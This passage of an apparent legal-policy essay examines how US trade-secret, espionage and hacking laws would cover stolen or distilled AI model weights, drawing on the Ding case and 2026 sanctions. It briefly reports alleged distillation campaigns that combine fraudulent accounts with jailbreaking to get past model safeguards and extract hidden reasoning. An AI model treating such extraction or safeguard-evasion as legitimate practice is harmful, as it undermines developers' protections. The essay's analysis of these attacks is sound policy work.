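Of these cases, Gong's is the closest to Ding's in time. Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They covered technology developed for the US government to detect nuclear missile launches, track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty, which usually shortens a sentence, but still received almost four times Ding's term, along with a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution. A court could clearly treat his theft as more dangerous because the technology was military. Google's files described commercial data centres, although their computing power also has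 military uses.

Ding's sentence looks weak as a deterrent. The government's experts had told the jury that the files would save a rival much of the design work, and the restitution is roughly what Rongshu had offered to pay him for 13 months' work. Ding had also worked to deceive people. Prosecutors said that, besides the false affidavit, he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president so that he could act as his own reference for MiraclePlus, and sent the firm a video in which he presented Google's technology as his product.

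The lack of evidence that Ding passed the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them, favored a lighter sentence. A judge has to punish what the defendant did, and most of the harm in this case remained hypothetical. A longer sentence probably would not have deterred Ding either, since he copied files for almost a year without Google noticing. Still, if thieves seldom get caught, courts can deter others only by how they punish the few who do, and an engineer weighing a valuable start-up against a small chance of a year in prison might well take the risk.

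### Whether China was the reason for the case

Others may object that Ding should not have faced such a prosecution. In April 2025, Chhabria himself said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prioritise cases of Chinese economic espionage. It produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and rights groups criticised it. The department ended the programme in 2022 and said it would pursue threats from China as part of a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Ding's lawyers told jurors that, like many Silicon Valley engineers, he had planned a company while still employed at a large one. Boome answered that it was no crime to start a business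 in China or "to want to help China succeed", and that the crime was taking someone else's technology.

The best evidence against the suspicion, at least for the theft counts, is the case of Anthony Levandowski, another Google engineer. He took files from Google's self-driving car project before he left to found a company that Uber soon bought. Federal prosecutors in the same district charged him even though no foreign government was involved. In 2020 he received an 18-month prison sentence for one count of trade-secret theft, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. This one case shows that prosecutors will charge a Google engineer over a theft with no connection to China, though it cannot show that they treat everyone alike.

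Chhabria's suspicion is more persuasive for the espionage counts. Prosecutors added them 11 months after the first indictment, and supported them largely with evidence of things almost any founder in China might do, such as citing national policy in a pitch or looking for public-sector customers. The country will always be relevant under a law about foreign governments, but jurors may treat ordinary business in China as evidence of loyalty to its government. Chhabria guards against that by insisting on separating the two.

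Law360 reported that Chhabria had already rejected the complaint that prosecutors had kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, so it played no part in the acquittal.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's October 2026 article *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which does not mention an appeal by the government. The law would allow one despite the constitutional ban on trying someone twice, because an appeals court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without a new trial. Prosecutors ordinarily have 30 days to file. If they appealed and won, Ding would be sentenced on seven more counts, each carrying up to 15 years.

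## How well these laws would protect model weights

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of its espionage convictions against Ding, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The case will not show how the law treats model weights, because prosecutors never accused Ding of taking any. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, alleging that departing employees had taken trade secrets, but that dispute was mainly about source code and business information. Lawyers still have to reason about weights from the general definition of a trade secret.

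### Weights as a trade secret

Closed models meet the secrecy condition easily. The company keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send questions and get answers without receiving the file. Sharing the file with employees and cloud providers under a confidentiality agreement does not make it public. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, as Meta and DeepSeek have done, can no longer claim those weights as a trade secret, though its training data and methods may still qualify.

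Economic value is easier to prove for weights than it was for Google's documents. The documents described parts of a data centre that a rival would still have had to build, whereas a weights file is the finished product. The owner can charge high prices for access only because others don't have the file. A defendant's best argument would probably be that the model was old, since a rival gains little by stealing an old model once a free one performs as well. But what matters is the file's value when the thief took it. In the Comet case, the Ninth Circuit said the owner had to show that its designs were trade secrets when they were misappropriated.

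The law requires only modest security. Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions even though more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents. A laboratory that let only a few hundred employees use the weights, encrypted the file and logged every access would have a much stronger case. Those measures might not keep out a foreign intelligence service, but the law does not require them to.

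A leak can end trade-secret protection even if the owner did nothing wrong. In 1995 a federal judge in Virginia, ruling in a dispute over Scientology texts, held that a trade secret posted on the internet is effectively in the public domain. But in a 2004 case about DVD copy protection, a California appeals court accepted that a secret can survive a posting so obscure or brief that competitors do not learn of it. A leading model's weights would be very unlikely to stay obscure. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. After a leak like that, prosecutors could still charge the person who took the file while it was secret, but a company that downloaded it once it was generally known would not be using a trade secret.

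### An employee copies the weights for a foreign start-up

An employee who steals model weights commits theft of trade secrets, the crime for which Ding went to prison. Prosecutors would have to prove the same elements as they did against him, but this should be easier because the case would involve only one file, and an employee could not plausibly have wanted it as a record of their own work.

An economic espionage charge would again require a link to a foreign government, and the timing problem might be worse than it was in Ding's case. An employee could copy the weights in one evening, and prosecutors would need evidence of what that person intended that evening.

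The employee can be arrested while still in the United States, but probably not after flying to China, which has no extradition treaty with Washington. The start-up is much harder to punish. If it were American, the laboratory could sue for the development costs the start-up had avoided and ask a judge to ban it from using the weights. Judge David Hamilton, who wrote the Comet opinion, added in a separate concurrence that an owner can have both remedies. But a start-up with no property in the United States could ignore both and keep running the model. Whichever statute applies, the stolen material is gone, as The Next Web pointed out about Google's documents.

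### A state's hackers take them from abroad

Economic espionage fits this case best. Intelligence officers who break into a laboratory's servers plainly mean to benefit their government, so prosecutors would have little trouble proving that intent, which they failed to prove against Ding. Breaking into a server in California should count as an act in the United States, so the economic espionage statute would apply even if the hackers were abroad. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also covers the break-in and does not require the information to be a trade secret.

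Prosecutors would have to show which individual carried out the theft, possibly without revealing how US intelligence agencies know. Then they would have to bring that person to court, which seldom happens. The US Treasury accused Zhou Shuai, a data broker in Shanghai, of arranging the sale in early 2021 of documents stolen from a US defence contractor. Zhou obtained some of his data with the help of Yin Kecheng, who allegedly broke into the Treasury's own network in 2024, according to the law firm Willkie. Prosecutors unsealed indictments against both men in March 2025, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on them, but both were fugitives.

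Such defendants usually face trial only if they travel. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited experts from aviation companies, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer from GE Aviation. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and in 2022 a US judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Hackers have less reason to risk travel because they can steal a file without meeting anyone.

### Someone leaks the weights to everyone

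An employee might instead post the weights online because they believe no company should control such a model. The trade-secret crimes are hard to apply to this person. Section 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, but the leaker may not care whether anyone makes money. The leaker may also neither intend nor know that a foreign government will benefit, as § 1831 requires.

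Prosecutors could argue that a leaker who hopes start-ups will build products on the model intends to benefit them economically. They could also point out that anyone who posts a leading US model on the open internet can expect foreign governments to download it. But Chhabria's ruling suggests that at least some judges will require proof that the leaker knew this would happen, rather than just expected it.

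The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fill the gap, depending on how the leaker got the file. The Act punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access, whatever their motive. If the information is worth more than $5,000, a first offence carries up to five years in prison. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), however, the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. An engineer who uses a colleague's password to reach the weights breaks this law, but one whose job includes opening the file probably does not break it by leaking the weights.

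The laboratory could sue the leaker, since the civil statute covers disclosure without consent and does not require a profit motive. Once identified, a leaker in the United States would be easy enough to bring to court, but could not pay what the model cost. The court could order the leaker to delete the file, but this would not remove the copies other people had already downloaded.

### A rival distils the model through its public interface

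Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival sends the original model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The rival's model has different weights but gains some of the original's abilities, and the original file never leaves its owner's servers. AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, called this kind of distillation vital in July 2026 and condemned only the "large-scale, covert" kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

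US law normally lets people discover a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), and under § 1839(6) "improper means" do not include reverse engineering or independent derivation. A rival that bought access to a model under its own name and studied the answers would therefore have a good defence to a trade-secret charge. It might breach terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models, but that is a matter of contract. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such terms, partly because copyright probably protects neither the weights nor most of the outputs.

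The defence is weaker if the rival lied to get access, because § 1839(6) lists misrepresentation as an improper means. US laboratories allege such deception. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Defense One (2026). In the same month OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil US models "through new, obfuscated methods".

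The White House made similar accusations in an April 23 memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. It described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, that combined proxy accounts with jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get round a model's safeguards (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). The administration also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). The dispute grew after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16. Some accused the company of distilling it from US models (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models drew on GPT. China's commerce ministry accused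 Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies on "various fabricated grounds".

Even if the accounts were fraudulent, prosecutors would have to identify the secret the rival took. Answers that a company sends to millions of customers are hard to describe as secret. Hidden reasoning is easier to describe that way, because many models write out their working before they answer and companies often show users only a summary of it. Anthropic reported in October that distillers were trying to extract this kind of reasoning from Claude (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

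An AI company could also rely on *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor's program collected millions of life-insurance quotes from a free website. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so much of Compulife's database could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison is imperfect because the quotes were the contents of the database, while a model's answers are not its weights.

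The Comet ruling makes such a claim harder to win in the western states, where many AI companies have their headquarters, because the owner must show that the secret was not readily ascertainable by proper means, which include reverse engineering. The trial judge had told the jury that a secret is readily ascertainable if others could lawfully obtain it "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense", whether or not the defendant used a lawful method. Comet had argued that a defendant could not escape liability by showing it could have found the information some other way, but the appeals court called this reading of the federal statute "quite erroneous".

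An employee who steals weights could therefore argue that an honest rival might have worked them out. The argument should fail, because nobody can recover billions of exact numbers from a model's answers with modest effort. Researchers who tried to extract weights through public interfaces got only small parts of a model. The burden matters more if the alleged secret is an ability or a style of reasoning, since a rival might have learned that from ordinary paid queries. The scale of the alleged campaigns would then help the owner, because 16 million exchanges look like considerable effort.

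*9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law* (Wiseman and Weikel, 2026) treats the ruling as evidence of a major problem with the civil statute. Comet has asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the Ninth Circuit's decision. The same definition applies in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it is met. They would also have the usual difficulty reaching a company in China.

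### Sanctions on defendants abroad

Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or the people who profit are overseas, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's article *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* points out. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, gives the government another way to act against them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have happened on or after January 5, 2023, and pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy.

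The Act is much easier to apply than § 1831 because "knowingly" covers people who should have known, the beneficiary need not be a government, and there is no trial. The president can also list those who significantly supported the theft, companies that a listed party owns or controls, and their chief executives and directors.

The government first used the Act in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies that dealt in stolen hacking tools. An insider who had sold trade secrets to Zelenyuk's business received 87 months in prison, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

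On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft in the Ding case, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). It listed Zhisuan for taking part in or benefiting from the theft and the investment firm MiraclePlus for supporting it. The other three were two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of the funds owns. Rongshu, which had offered Ding a job while he was uploading files, was not listed.

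The Act requires at least five measures against each entity, from a list of twelve. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), published by the Treasury office that administers sanctions, sets out the five it chose:

- It froze the entities' property within US reach and banned transactions with them, except imports of goods.
- US financial institutions may not lend an entity more than $10 million in any 12 months.
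- The entities may not take part in foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction.
- Banks may not make payments or transfer credit under US jurisdiction in which an entity has an interest.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The first measure blocks property, so China Money Network's description of the sanctions list as "non-blocking" is misleading here. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that a licence lets companies wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates until January 19, 2027, but does not cover Zhisuan. It also reports that the State Department did not find that MiraclePlus itself took any of Google's files.

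MiraclePlus signed its investment in November 2023, more than six months after the main series of uploads ended. A similar gap helped Ding on the espionage counts, but the government still treated MiraclePlus's investment as support for the theft. Other foreign investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. Sanctions could do serious harm to a fund that needs dollars or American backers, but almost none to an intelligence service or a start-up that raises its money and finds its customers inside China. Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. The Act expires in January 2030 unless Congress renews it.

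### Copying takes hours and prosecution takes years

Google discovered what Ding had done about 19 months after his first upload, and he was sentenced about 51 months after it. A thief could copy a model's weights much faster. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second (8 trillion bits divided by 1 billion bits per second is 8,000 seconds). Once a copy is abroad, neither a criminal sentence nor an injunction can bring it back.

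Prosecution can still deter insiders, who have careers, homes and savings in the United States and whose names appear in access logs. The 87-month sentence in the Russian case is probably a better warning to them than Ding's. Prosecution does much less to deter foreign hackers, who may well be the more capable thieves.

The law could also prevent theft indirectly by encouraging better security, because a company that neglects it may lose its trade-secret protection. But the required standard of security can't be very high, since a thief was convicted of stealing Google's secrets even though the company had failed to notice a year of uploads. A laboratory that wants to keep its lead over rivals already has a stronger reason to guard its weights.

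Some security measures slow the copying itself. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a laboratory capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to copy, giving staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

### Proposals to change the law

The Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act, a bill from July 2026, would count any company domiciled in China as a foreign instrumentality. That would make the case of the foreign start-up easier to charge, but it would not help bring the start-up before a US court. The bill would probably also have saved Ding's espionage convictions, since Chhabria found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. But it would largely erase the difference between stealing for a government and stealing for a business,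 and critics already suspect prosecutors of treating ordinary dealings with China as disloyalty.

In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill aimed at distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The committee vote was unanimous, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, called such attacks the latest form of Chinese "economic coercion" and theft (PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*).

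Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States already had the ability to sanction companies over distillation, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act is a doubtful basis for such sanctions because it uses § 1839's definition of a trade secret, so the government would first have to decide that distillation takes one. The new bill avoids this problem by targeting the extraction of "key technical features" from closed models. But researchers and competitors legitimately study closed models by asking them large numbers of questions, so officials would need a clear way to tell such study from extraction. Zhou noted that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation.

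Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic has pressed for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through distillation. Unlike trade-secret law, limits on chip sales also hinder a thief who already has the weights but lacks the hardware to run them. In October, Anthropic also stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract Claude's reasoning.

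Lawmakers could instead require laboratories to secure their weights. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and critics feared that its wider liability rules would discourage developers from publishing open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out models by size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security. He objected to the bill's overall approach, so a narrower law covering only the security of unpublished weights might avoid the same objection.
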